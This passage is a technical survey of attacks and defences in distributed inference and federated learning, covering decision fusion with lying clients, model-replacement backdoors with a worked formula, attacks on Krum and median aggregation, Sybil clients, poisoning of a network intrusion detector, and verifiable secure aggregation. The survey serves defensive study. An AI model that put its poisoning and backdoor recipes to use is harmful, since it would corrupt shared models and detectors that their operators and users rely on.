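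If half the clients always flip their verdicts, comparing the clients reveals two groups that contradict each other, but not which group is honest. The fusion centre needs outside knowledge to choose between them. *Adaptive Learning of Byzantines' Behavior in Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2011) reports a method that identifies liars, whatever their share of the network, by comparing each client's behaviour with that expected of an honest one. The method needs a very long record to work well.

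### What the game-theoretic analyses find

Both sides can adapt, so *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game. The liars choose how often to flip their verdicts, trying to maximise the fusion centre's errors. The fusion centre guesses that rate and looks for the sequence of true states that best explains all the reports over several rounds. It considers every possible set of liars and doesn't have to discard any classifier. The solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

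The simulations used twenty clients whose own verdicts were wrong 10 per cent of the time. The error rates below are for each method at equilibrium. "Discarding suspects" removes clients with a bad record, and the optimum rule is the one just described.

| Liars among twenty clients | Majority | Discarding suspects, 10 rounds | Optimum rule, 4 rounds | Optimum rule, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
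| Exactly 6 | 1.6% | 0.015% | 0.038% | 0.012% |
| Exactly 8 | 12.6% | 0.28% | 0.4% | 0.041% |
| Exactly 9 | 27.9% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 0.16% |
| Each client lies with probability 0.45 | 36.3% | 33.4% | 33.1% | 33.1% |

With exactly nine liars, ten rounds of history reduce the error rate from 27.9 per cent to 0.16 per cent. But these figures rely on the strong assumption that the fusion centre is given the exact number of liars. In the last row it is given only the average, which is also nine, and the history hardly reduces the error rate. In that case there is a 41 per cent chance that at least half the clients are liars, and the fusion centre can't detect when this happens.

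The liars' best strategy depends on how easily the fusion centre can identify them. If it can't, they should flip every verdict. But once it identifies a client that always flips, the optimum rule reverses that client's verdicts, which makes them as useful as an honest client's. The liars then do better to flip half their verdicts, which makes their reports pure noise. A longer record makes liars easier to identify, so they choose this strategy more often. With eight liars, its equilibrium probability is 0.18 with four rounds and 0.92 with ten; otherwise they flip every verdict.

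*Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) includes a case with the same numbers as the worked example, eleven clients and five liars. Over nine rounds, a fusion centre given the exact number of liars and how often they flip their verdicts gets 0.46 per cent of its decisions wrong if they always flip and 0.93 per cent if they flip half the time. If the honest clients are 90 per cent accurate, as in the paper's plots, a simple majority vote gets 31.5 per cent wrong when the liars always flip.

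The optimum rule takes a lot of computation because it must consider every possible sequence of states and, for each one, sum over the possible sets of liars. Ten rounds have 1,024 possible sequences, and each further round doubles that number. Abrardo and colleagues found a shortcut for the sum, which replaces 167,960 terms with about a hundred steps for nine liars among twenty, but it doesn't reduce the number of sequences.

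*Deep Learning for Resilient Adversarial Decision Fusion in Byzantine Networks* (Kallas, 2024) instead trains a neural network on simulated reports to output the true states directly. The paper reports an error rate of 0.0 for the network in several settings where the optimum rule makes errors. In one of them, where each client lies with probability 0.45, the optimum rule gets a third of decisions wrong. No method can beat the optimum rule on the problem for which it is optimal, so the network was probably tested on a different task, with data that was easier or gave it information the rule lacked. A trained network may still be a good way to avoid the computation that the optimum rule requires, but this comparison doesn't establish that it is more accurate.

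Another assumption in these games is that a liar flips verdicts at a fixed rate, whatever is at stake. In other models, attackers lie only when their votes can change the outcome, or they track how suspicious they look and report honestly until the suspicion fades. Abrardo and colleagues leave it to future work to model attackers who concentrate on the most uncertain cases.

### Finding one faulty classifier in a batch

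Shicht and Cassuto (2025), in *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference*, apply the comparison of reports to machine-learning ensembles, in which several models classify the same input and the majority vote decides the result. They assume that at most one classifier is faulty and that each of its outputs reaches the server flipped with probability ε. The server uses the outputs for a whole batch of inputs to try to identify the faulty classifier before counting the votes.

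Counting how often each classifier says 1 doesn't work. If half the inputs belong to each class, flipping leaves the proportions unchanged. The paper therefore proposes three detectors that compare classifiers with each other:

- The blind detector needs no prior information. It picks the classifier that disagrees most often with the majority of the others.
- The agreement detector knows how often each pair normally agrees, for example from training data, and picks the classifier whose agreement with the rest has fallen furthest.
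- The likelihood detector asks how improbable a classifier's outputs and agreements would be if it were working normally. It accuses nobody unless the result passes a threshold.

The agreement detector scores each of the eleven classifiers by how far its average agreement with the other ten falls. Two independent classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate agree 82 per cent of the time, because both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. If one of them always flips its verdict, they agree 18 per cent of the time. The detector scales this fall so that the faulty classifier's expected score equals ε, which is 1 here. Each of the other ten is compared with one faulty classifier and nine sound ones, so its expected score is 0.1.

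Shicht and Cassuto trained ensembles of four neural networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of images. They flipped the outputs of one randomly chosen network in each ensemble and tested batches of 100, 200 and 300 images, running 10,000 batches per setting and averaging the results over 50 ensembles. Without detection, accuracy fell linearly as ε rose. With the blind detector, once ε was large enough, accuracy was close to that of an ideal system that always removes the right network. When ε was near zero, the blind detector identified the chosen network about one time in four, which is no better than chance.

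An ensemble of four makes wrong accusations look less harmful than they often are. The blind detector always removes a classifier, but if the classifiers are equally good and independent, a vote of four with ties broken at random is exactly as accurate as a vote of three. Removing an honest classifier from an ensemble of five would reduce accuracy somewhat. The random flips also represent a bad connection or a failing chip better than they represent an adversary, who could choose which images to misreport or take control of a second classifier.

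### When errors are not independent

The calculations so far assume that honest classifiers make separate mistakes. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of inputs fool all eleven classifiers, perhaps because they learned from the same data, and that their remaining errors are independent. Each is still 90 per cent accurate. But the majority, with no liars at all, is now wrong 5 per cent of the time instead of 0.03 per cent, about 170 times as often. Adding more classifiers of the same kind doesn't help. In the extreme case, eleven copies of one model that receive the same input give the same answer and are no better than one copy. (They can still expose a client that didn't run the model, which is the purpose of repeating a job on several machines.)

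Shared errors also distort the weighted rule, because it counts the same evidence several times. They make liars harder to identify too, since a classifier that is right when all the others are wrong disagrees with them just as a liar would. The agreement detector is less affected, because its baseline is how often each pair actually agrees, including when both are wrong. But an attacker whose lies resemble the usual shared mistakes would be harder to find.

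Liars are more dangerous when they coordinate, because they can choose when to give the same wrong verdict. Suppose the five liars among the eleven classifiers compare their verdicts before reporting. Their majority verdict is right 99.1 per cent of the time, and all five report its opposite. The fusion centre's error rate rises from 31.5 to 46.5 per cent, almost as high as if the liars had known the truth.

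Liars can also coordinate to avoid detection. Kallas models liars who invent a common sequence of states and report it with the same error rate as honest clients. Any two liars then agree 82 per cent of the time, as do any two honest clients. The fusion centre therefore receives reports from two equally consistent groups that differ only in size and in what they report. If it accepts the larger group's reports, its decision is only as reliable as its count of clients, and one owner with many invented identities can easily coordinate them.

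## False model updates in federated learning

The rules for combining verdicts assume one true state, which honest classifiers report with occasional mistakes. Federated learning has no such state. Clients send changes to a shared model, and two honest clients with different data can send opposite changes.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging, which is still the usual method. One of their examples is a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word without sending anyone's messages to a server. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. One round of training goes like this:

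1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, w.
2. Each client splits its own data into small batches. For each batch, it works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the model's errors, and makes that change to its copy. It may go through its data several times.
3. Client k sends back its new model, w_k, or just the difference, w_k − w, which is its update.
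4. The server averages the updates, giving each client a weight in proportion to the number of examples it trained on, and adds the average to w.

McMahan and colleagues expect the data to be uneven. Each phone holds one person's messages, which don't represent the whole population, and some people type far more than others. Suppose raising one parameter makes the model more likely to predict "leave" after "sick". A nurse's phone might push it up, while a teenager's phone pushes it down because the teenager writes "sick beat". Both updates are right for the data they came from. If a third phone also pushes the parameter down, the server can't determine whether its owner writes like the teenager or made up the update. Checking would require the messages, which federated learning is designed to keep on the phone. The owner can also run the training program correctly on invented messages.

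### What one client can do to an average

Suppose seven clients with equal amounts of data propose changing one parameter by −1, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7. The average change is 2. An adversary who controls one of the clients that sent 2 wants the parameter to fall by 10 instead. The other six updates add up to 12, so the adversary's client sends −82, and the average becomes (12 − 82)/7 = −10. In general, if there are n clients and the others' updates add up to S, a client can produce any average T by sending nT − S. It can do this for every parameter at once and so choose the entire model. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights can tolerate even one Byzantine client.

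In practice the attacker doesn't know S, but rarely needs to. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, called their method model replacement. Let G be the current model, X the model the attacker wants, and L_i the model that client i returns. The server computes

new model = G + (η/n) × the sum of (L_i − G),

where n is now the total number of clients and η is a rate that the server sets. The attacker returns

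L = G + (n/η)(X − G).

The server multiplies the attacker's update by η/n, which cancels the scaling and leaves X − G. The new model is therefore X plus the other clients' changes. Once training is nearly finished, those changes mostly cancel each other out, so the new model is close to X.

An attacker who wants to ruin the shared model can try to replace it with any bad one, which researchers call an untargeted attack. A backdoor attack instead plants one chosen error, so the replacement is a copy of the current model with some extra training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. Ten of the classifier's 100 clients took part in each training round. One client controlled by the attacker in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent, without reducing accuracy on other pictures. The backdoor then faded as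 honest clients continued training. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, eight malicious clients were enough to make the model finish a chosen sentence with the attacker's word half the time.

Tests on the server's own examples will reveal a ruined model, but they may not reveal a small loss of accuracy because the model's accuracy without the attack is unknown. A backdoor has almost no effect on these tests unless they happen to include its trigger, such as a car with racing stripes.

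### Clients that skip the training

A free-rider wants the finished model, or a payment for taking part, without using electricity to train. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that the federated-learning software of the time didn't verify that clients had trained correctly. The simplest way to free-ride is to return the received model unchanged, an update of 0. If the two clients that sent 2 in the example do this, the average falls from 2 to 1.4, so the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

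A free-rider that takes part in two successive rounds can also disguise itself by subtracting the older model from the newer one and sending back the difference with a little random noise. The result is close to the average of the previous round's updates, so it may look more normal than the update of an honest client with unusual data.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Several rules try to limit what a false client can do by replacing the average.

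- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and uses the middle value of the proposed changes.
- The trimmed mean also takes each parameter separately. It drops the m largest and m smallest values and averages the rest, where m is the number of false clients the server expects.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. If the server expects f false clients among n, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The server adopts the update with the smallest total and discards all the others. Multi-Krum selects several updates this way and averages them.

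The table applies these rules to the seven clients, with m and f both set to 2. The two clients that originally sent 2 misbehave, and the other five still send −1, 0, 1, 3 and 7.

| Rule | All honest | Two send −100 | Two send 0 (free-riders) | Two send −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | −27.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Median | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Krum | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

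All three rules work against the crude lie of −100. Krum, for example, adds up the squared distances from each update to its three nearest neighbours. The update of 1 gets a total of 9 (its neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 2), while each −100 gets 19,801.

The last two columns are less encouraging. When two clients send −1, the plain average gives the best result, and Krum moves the parameter the wrong way. The false updates are identical to one that an honest client sent, so the server can't reject them for their value without rejecting the honest one too. Krum selects this value because the three identical updates are at distance zero from each other. Free-riders benefit in the same way, because with Krum or the median, two idle clients stop this parameter from moving at all.

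If fewer than half the clients are false, the median always lies within the range of the honest values. So does the trimmed mean, if m is at least the number of false clients. Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows two false clients among seven or 48 among 100. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts Krum to tolerate any minority of false clients.

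These guarantees are weak when honest clients disagree. For a slightly adapted Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared error is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the variance of the honest updates. If all honest clients agree, the error is zero. In the example, the factor is 10 and the variance is 8, so the guarantee permits an error of almost 9 when the honest average is 2.

The "Little Is Enough" attack exploits this room by estimating the average and standard deviation of the honest updates and having every false client send a value a modest number of standard deviations from that average. (The −1 in the example is about one standard deviation below the honest average.) *Fall of Empires* (2019) shows that false updates can reverse the direction of training. If the honest updates are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and the false ones are −4 and −2, the honest average is 0.1 but the median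 of all five is −0.1. Against Krum, the false clients all send the same small negative multiple of the honest average. In a model with millions of parameters, honest updates are usually far apart, so Krum selects one of the identical false updates near the middle. The proof assumes that the attacker knows every honest update.

When data is spread unevenly across clients, some of these rules also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, unevenly among 1,000 honest clients. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6 per cent accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2 and the median 84.2. Krum reached only 46.9, because it uses a single client's update in each round.

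Multi-Krum has worked under easier conditions. In *Biscotti*, Shayan, Fung and colleagues built it into a system without a central server, and the model trained successfully although 30 per cent of the participants were adversaries. But they assumed that clients draw their data evenly, and the adversaries only mislabelled examples. They excluded backdoors and attackers who adapt to the defence.

All these rules also require the server to read each update, which it can't do if it uses secure aggregation to protect the clients' privacy.

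### How many false clients an attacker can control

Early papers on untargeted attacks usually assumed that the attacker controlled 20 to 50 per cent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, argued that this was absurd for a large service. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so 25 per cent would mean about 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy or break into the phones, avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. An attacker with that much control could make more money by stealing passwords.

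They proposed much lower limits. An attacker who feeds false data to the ordinary app might reach 0.1 per cent of clients, and one who breaks into phones and writes the updates directly might reach 0.01 per cent. They then tested existing attacks, and stronger ones of their own, on three datasets with 1,000 to 34,000 clients. The server chose 25 to 50 clients per round.

When the server used plain averaging and 0.01 per cent of clients sent false updates, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4 to 76.4 per cent on a set of shopping records. (For a set of handwritten characters, the loss is 10 points in the paper's introduction but about 2 in its results section.) With Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or norm-bounding, the loss was at most one point. Norm-bounding is the simplest of these defences. The server shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit to that limit,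 then averages as usual. This takes almost as little computation as plain averaging, whereas the computation for Multi-Krum grows with the square of the number of clients in the round.

The losses are small mainly because the server rarely picks a false client. If one client in 10,000 is false and the server picks 50, only about one round in 200 includes a false client. But this protects a plain average less than the figures suggest. Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, and their attack on plain averaging uses an update so large that one is enough to wreck the model, so the score may partly reflect how good the model was before the attack. The results for norm-bounding and the other defences are more convincing. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients sending false updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no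 accuracy, and norm-bounding lost less than five points.

Shejwalkar and colleagues, who consider 0.01 per cent the practical limit on the proportion of false clients, study only untargeted attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model trained by plain averaging, using eight false clients among 80,000, which is exactly that limit. A low proportion of false clients therefore doesn't rule out backdoors on its own, though limiting the length of updates would make this backdoor harder to plant, because the attack relies on scaling up the false updates.

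Another assumption is that the service already keeps out Sybil attacks. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) drops this assumption for less well-defended services. Houmansadr is an author of both papers. The new paper distinguishes compromised clients, which are real users' devices, from fake ones, dozens of which an attacker can run on one computer. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the right app with real data, so a compromised client costs $100 and a fake one $1.

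In tests on CIFAR-10, the server took the median of the clients' updates, and the attacker controlled a fifth of the clients. Compromising 200 real clients for $20,000 reduced accuracy to 10.6 per cent, about the same as random guessing. Using fake clients with no real data reduced it to 32.8 per cent for $251. The attacker could also compromise one real client, train an image generator on its photographs and give the generated images to 249 fake clients, which reduced accuracy to 13.3 per cent for $250.

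In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) describe an attack that needs no real data. They noticed that earlier attacks often pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next, so the changes cancelled out. Their attack picks a random direction for each parameter at the start and keeps to it. If the model stops moving that way, the attacker infers that the server is filtering out the false updates, and responds by making them smaller. Even if the defence removes most of the effect in each round, the rest accumulates.

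Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to 1,200 real ones. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from about 35 per cent to 90 per cent, no better than random guessing, under each of four defences (the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and norm-bounding). With only 60 fake clients, the attack still broke six of the eight defences they tested, though not Multi-Krum. They also tested a check for clients whose updates always point the same way. The attacker evaded it by reversing a little over 8 per cent of the directions at random.

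Sixty fake clients among 1,260 are nearly 5 per cent, hundreds of times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for false updates. The results are therefore compatible, and the dispute is about how easily an attacker can register clients. The low figure seems more plausible for a keyboard maker that can check whether each phone is genuine. A service that accepts anyone who runs its software has little reason to rely on that figure, because Douceur's argument about invented identities applies.

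Recent attack papers still mostly assume a large share of false clients. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) describes a backdoor attack whose updates resemble honest ones. The attack outperformed four earlier ones in most tests against three kinds of defence. *XFED* (2026) shows that false clients can do damage without coordinating. In its tests, 1 to 30 per cent of clients were false, and some tests had 10,000 clients, with 1 per cent taking part in each round. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (September 2026) assumes that 5 to 45 per cent of at most 300 clients are false.

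In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the success of backdoor attacks depends on test conditions. They ran six attacks on image, text and tabular data, using plain averaging and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under more realistic conditions, with uneven data, slow devices and dropped connections, success depended heavily on the dataset. Several attacks still worked well on images and text, but on a set of hospital records, one attack remained consistently effective while three others did much worse.

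Model replacement was one of the weak performers, but it depends on attackers scaling up their updates, which Chen and colleagues didn't allow. They ruled out scaling because it reduces the model's ordinary accuracy and so gives the attacker away. But that works only if someone is checking. All 14 federated-learning platforms they list offer plain averaging, and only three include a rule such as Krum. Their tests also used 1 to 10 per cent false clients, so the results are weak evidence about backdoors at the far lower shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues expect.

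### A poisoned anomaly detector

A limit of 0.01 per cent is meaningless in a system with a few hundred clients, because one client already exceeds it. Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) tested such a system in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, as part of SHERPA, a project on the risks of machine-learning systems. The system was meant to detect intruders on a network of 247 computers, and an intruder who takes over one of them controls a client.

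The detector recorded which programs launched which. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and other programs often start the Windows command prompt, but Word hardly ever starts the command prompt. If it does, someone has probably opened a malicious attachment. For 24 hours, each computer counted the launches for each pair of launching and launched program. It then sent its table of counts to the server, which added the tables together. The combined table covered about 22.5 million launches and 41,975 different pairs.

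The detector scored each pair by comparing how often it occurred with how often it would occur by chance, given how common the two programs were. Lower scores were more suspicious. The 90 per cent of launches with the highest scores went into category 1, the next 9 per cent into category 10, and so on up to category 90 for the most suspicious.

The intruder wants a program they control to launch another without attracting attention. The simplest method is to report many such launches so the pair looks common. This always worked when the false client added 20 per cent to the number it had calculated. For less common programs, it took only a few hundred or a few thousand false launches.

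A subtler method leaves the target pair alone. The false client reports launches of many other rare pairs with very low scores. Because the thresholds between categories are percentiles, they move down, and the target ends up above some of them. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on two pairs that had each occurred once in the whole network:

| Target launch | False launches reported | Category before | Category after |
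|---|---|---|---|
| fshoster32.exe starts chrome.exe | 9,047 | 50 | 30 |
| OfficeClickToRun.exe starts rundll32.exe | 345,466 | 40 | 10 |

After the update, all 247 computers used the poisoned model, so the detector would underrate the launch on any of them. If each threshold is a tenth of the previous one, as with the first two, category 40 contains about 2,000 of a day's launches, which an analyst might examine, and category 10 contains about two million, which is too many for anyone to read through.

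The false reports were hard to notice. An average client reported 91,007 launches, so an extra 9,047 didn't stand out. The larger attack would stand out on most computers, but one honest client had reported 5.6 million launches, and an intruder on that machine could easily have hidden the attack. Looking for outliers didn't help, because honest computers with different users had completely different tables. Using a median would remove the very events the detector needs, because most computers never see any given rare pair, so its median count is zero.

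Kirichenko and colleagues recommend that clients send proportions instead of counts, so that each client has equal weight and contributes 0.4 per cent of the total. That would probably block the larger attack, which needed 1.5 per cent, but not the smaller one, which needed only 0.04 per cent. Monitoring the thresholds for sudden changes would also catch the larger attack, but the smaller one looks like ordinary daily variation. Comparing each client's table with its own earlier ones is more promising, because usage varies less over time on one computer than it does between computers. This comparison can still miss an attack that adds only a few hundred launches, and it is much less useful if the intruder controlled the computer from its first report.

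## Checking reports the server is not allowed to read

The server in the intrusion-detection test could read each computer's table. Many federated-learning systems prevent the server from reading individual model updates, because an update can reveal a lot about the data it was computed from. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that reconstruct training examples from an update or work out whether a particular record was in the training data.

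The usual way to keep clients' reports private from the server is secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the reports but no single report. With only the sum, the server can't take a median or look for outliers.

### Adding numbers that nobody can see

Suppose three clients hold the numbers 7, 3 and 9, and two servers, A and B, want the total. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so everyone keeps only the last two digits. The first client picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 52, and sends it to A. The client then sends 55 to B, because 52 + 55 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. The other clients split their numbers the same way.

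| Client | Number | Share sent to A | Share sent to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 52 | 55 |
| 2 | 3 | 81 | 22 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | 95 |
| Total, modulo 100 | 19 | 47 | 72 |

Each server adds up its own column and announces the result. Since 47 + 72 = 119, the total modulo 100 is 19. This technique is called additive secret sharing. One share alone reveals nothing about the client's number, because every value from 0 to 99 is equally likely whatever that number is. For a model update, the client shares each parameter this way, with a much larger modulus.

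Secure aggregation can also work with one server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its report and the other subtracts. The server sees only scrambled reports, but the random numbers cancel out in the sum.

Suppose the numbers should lie between 0 and 10, but the third client sends shares of 60, 14 to A and 46 to B. The total becomes 70, but neither server can detect the problem from its share. Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* that the shares of an invalid number look exactly like those of a valid one.

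### Proving that a hidden number is in range

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's Prio system (2017) makes each client attach a proof that its report is valid, and the client splits the proof between the servers along with the report. For a number from 0 to 10, a simplified version goes like this:

1. The client writes its number as four digits, each 0 or 1, which are worth 1, 2, 4 and 3. They can add up to any whole number from 0 to 10 and to nothing else. It sends the servers shares of the digits.
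2. A digit d is 0 or 1 exactly when d² − d = 0. To prove this for all four digits at once, the client finds a polynomial f whose values at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the digits and whose value at 0 is random. It computes h = f² − f and sends shares of f(0) and of h.
3. The servers combine their shares to check that h is zero at 1, 2, 3 and 4. If h really equals f² − f, all four digits are valid.
4. To test that, the servers choose a random point r that the client can't predict. They reveal f(r) and h(r) to each other and check that h(r) = f(r)² − f(r). The random value at 0 keeps f(r) from revealing anything about the digits.

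If the client sends a false h, the two sides of the last equation are different polynomials of degree at most 8, so they agree at no more than 8 points. With a 64-bit prime as the modulus, the chance that r is one of them is less than one in a billion billion.

Privacy requires only one honest server, because A and B would have to pool their shares to read a report, but correctness requires both to be honest. If B announces 82 instead of 72, the total comes out as 29, and the clients' proofs do not prevent this. B could also tell a dishonest client the value of r in advance, so the client could prepare a false proof that passes.

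Sybil attacks threaten privacy here as well as accuracy. If whoever receives the total controls 99 of the 100 clients, they can subtract those clients' numbers from the total to learn the last client's number.

### The unfinished internet standards

Two documents are meant to turn this idea into a common standard. One, by Barnes and colleagues, specifies the cryptography, including Prio3, a faster descendant of Prio. It comes from the research arm of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which plans to publish it as an informational document rather than a standard. Draft 22 came out in August 2026.

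The other, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), specifies how clients and exactly two servers exchange the messages. It is intended as a standard, and draft 20 appeared on 21 October 2026. The working group has reached consensus but still has to write up the result before the IETF's steering group considers the draft, a step originally planned for December 2023.

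### A valid report can be false

Geoghegan and colleagues distinguish a valid report from a true one, which they call correct. If the protocol accepts times from 0 to 60 seconds, a user who spent 30 seconds on a task can report 60. The proof is meant only to rule out values outside that range, such as a million seconds or minus 20.

Still, the check limits how far false reports can move the average. Among 1,000 clients reporting times in that range, one liar can move it by at most 0.06 seconds, and ten liars by 0.6 seconds. Without the check, a single liar could set the average to anything.

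The limit helps only if honest reports fall in a narrow range. In the intrusion detector that Kirichenko and colleagues attacked, a cap on each client's total would have had to be high enough for the busiest honest computer. An average computer could then have added the false launches of the smaller attack without exceeding the cap.

### How privacy noise magnifies a lie

Clients can also protect their privacy without trusting any server by adding noise to their reports. In randomised response, a client with a yes-or-no answer reports the truth with probability p = exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)) and the opposite otherwise, where the privacy parameter ε controls the noise. At ε = 1 the client tells the truth 73 per cent of the time, and at ε = 0.1 only 52.5 per cent. This is a form of local differential privacy, which limits how much any one report can reveal about the person who sent it.

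The server knows p and can correct for it. If Y of the n reports are "yes", it estimates the number of people whose true answer is "yes" as

(Y − n(1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

Each "yes" therefore adds p/(2p − 1) to the estimate, which equals exp(ε)/(exp(ε) − 1), and each "no" subtracts 1/(exp(ε) − 1). At ε = 0.1, a "yes" adds 10.5 and a "no" subtracts 9.5. For honest clients, these contributions average 1 for a person whose answer is "yes" and 0 for one whose answer is "no". But a dishonest client can skip the randomisation and always send "yes", which counts as 10.5 people at ε = 0.1 and 1.6 at ε = 1.

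A range check can't catch these lies, because "yes" is a valid answer. Suppose 1 per cent of a million clients lie in this way at ε = 0.1. The estimate rises by about 105,000 people, while the standard deviation of the honest noise is only about 10,000. In a survey of 1,000 people, ten liars would add 105 to an estimate whose standard deviation is 316, so their effect would be hard to distinguish from the noise. Large surveys are more exposed because the effect of a fixed share of liars grows in proportion to the number of clients, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number.

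Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) showed in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that the problem affects every locally private protocol in which each client sends a single message without further interaction, not just randomised response. When privacy is strong or there are many possible answers, a small fraction of the clients can completely obscure the true distribution.

A client that lies about its answer but randomises it honestly still counts, on average, as one person. A client gains extra influence by not running the agreed program, so a proof that it ran the program would remove that influence. Alternatively, clients can secret-share their exact answers and let the servers add noise to the total. A false "yes" then counts as one person again, but the clients must again trust that one of the servers is honest.

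### Limits on the length of an update

EIFFeL, which Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues presented in 2022, applies Prio's approach to federated learning. Each client splits its update among the other clients, who work with the server to check a proof that the update obeys a public rule. A common rule is a norm bound, a limit B on the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In a plain average of n updates, one client can then move the model by at most B/n, which blocks the crude form of model replacement.

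A client can still send any update shorter than B, whether or not it trained on anything. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, tested how often an attacker could exploit this, using EIFFeL's rule without its cryptography. The attacker knew the rule and searched for an addition to an honest update that would turn one of the model's correct predictions into a wrong one. At its most effective strength, the attack worked in 89.5 per cent of cases on a small image classifier, 32 per cent on the language model BERT and 7 per cent on the newer Qwen3. Without any check, the figures were 100, 90 and 35 per cent.

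The test applied each false update on its own. In a real round the server would average it with honest updates, so these figures probably overstate what one client could do. But they show that a short update can still do harm.

### Filtering hidden updates, and proving that the filter ran

Krum and the trimmed mean compare clients' updates with each other, so a proof about one client's update isn't enough. In Kasyap and colleagues' system, PRoVeFL, two or more servers compare the updates while they are encrypted. Each client encrypts its update under a joint key, and all the servers must cooperate to decrypt anything. The servers compute the differences or distances between the updates, multiply the results by a secret random number, and decrypt only those products. The multiplication preserves the order of the results, so the servers can still find the update with the lowest Krum score.

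The servers also check each other. Every client publishes a commitment to each parameter, a value that prevents anyone from changing the parameter later. Each server uses the commitments to prove to the others that it calculated the differences correctly. An honest server that finds an error refuses to help with the decryption, so one honest server is enough to stop a false result.

When enforcing a simple limit on the size of each parameter, with 200 clients and 100,000 parameters, PRoVeFL took 0.18 seconds per client and 2.9 seconds per server, while Prio took 16.5 and 99.5 seconds. The better filters need more resources. Krum required 26 gigabytes of communication for the same number of clients and parameters because it compares every pair of client updates.

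The privacy claim looks weaker than the speed claim. The commitments contain no randomness of their own, so anyone who guesses a parameter can check the guess against the published value. Computers store parameters with limited precision, so there may be few enough possible values to try them all. The secret multiplier also roughly preserves the relative sizes of the differences, so the servers learn more than a sum.

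PRoVeFL doesn't require a client to show how it produced its update. Any falsified updates that Krum would accept unencrypted, such as a group of identical updates that are each slightly false, are also accepted under encryption.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles of prover and verifier. Its single server reads every update, so the clients have no privacy from it, but the server must prove to them or to an outside auditor that it filtered and averaged the updates as promised. The clients publish commitments that do contain randomness. The server then proves that it compared the direction of each update with the average direction, excluded those that differed too much, and averaged the rest. The proof reveals neither the updates nor which clients the server excluded. The verifier checks that the proof covers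 every commitment, so the server can't drop an honest client without being detected.

The proofs take minutes to produce and check, and they occupy hundreds of megabytes. Lesaignoux and colleagues consider this acceptable for a group of hospitals training a model on medical scans, but it would be a heavy burden for phones. Across six attacks and three datasets, the model lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, about the same as with an ordinary median (2.8). The filter was weakest against an attack called Min-sum, which keeps the false updates close to the others. With 40 per cent malicious clients on a set of handwritten characters, it classified only about 81 per cent of clients correctly.

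In the timing tests, the filter accepted any update within about 25 degrees of the average direction. A client can therefore add its own change at right angles to the average, nearly half as long as the rest of its update. The filter also ignores length, which the server restores before averaging, so an update that points in an acceptable direction but is far too long would seem to pass unless the server limits length separately.

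### Replaying a training step in secret

OPFL, the system that Su and colleagues propose, checks how the client produced its update. It relies on secure multi-party computation, in which several machines run a program on secret-shared data without any of them seeing the data. A committee of verifiers uses this to repeat some of the client's training:

1. Before training, the client pays a deposit and publishes a commitment to its training data.
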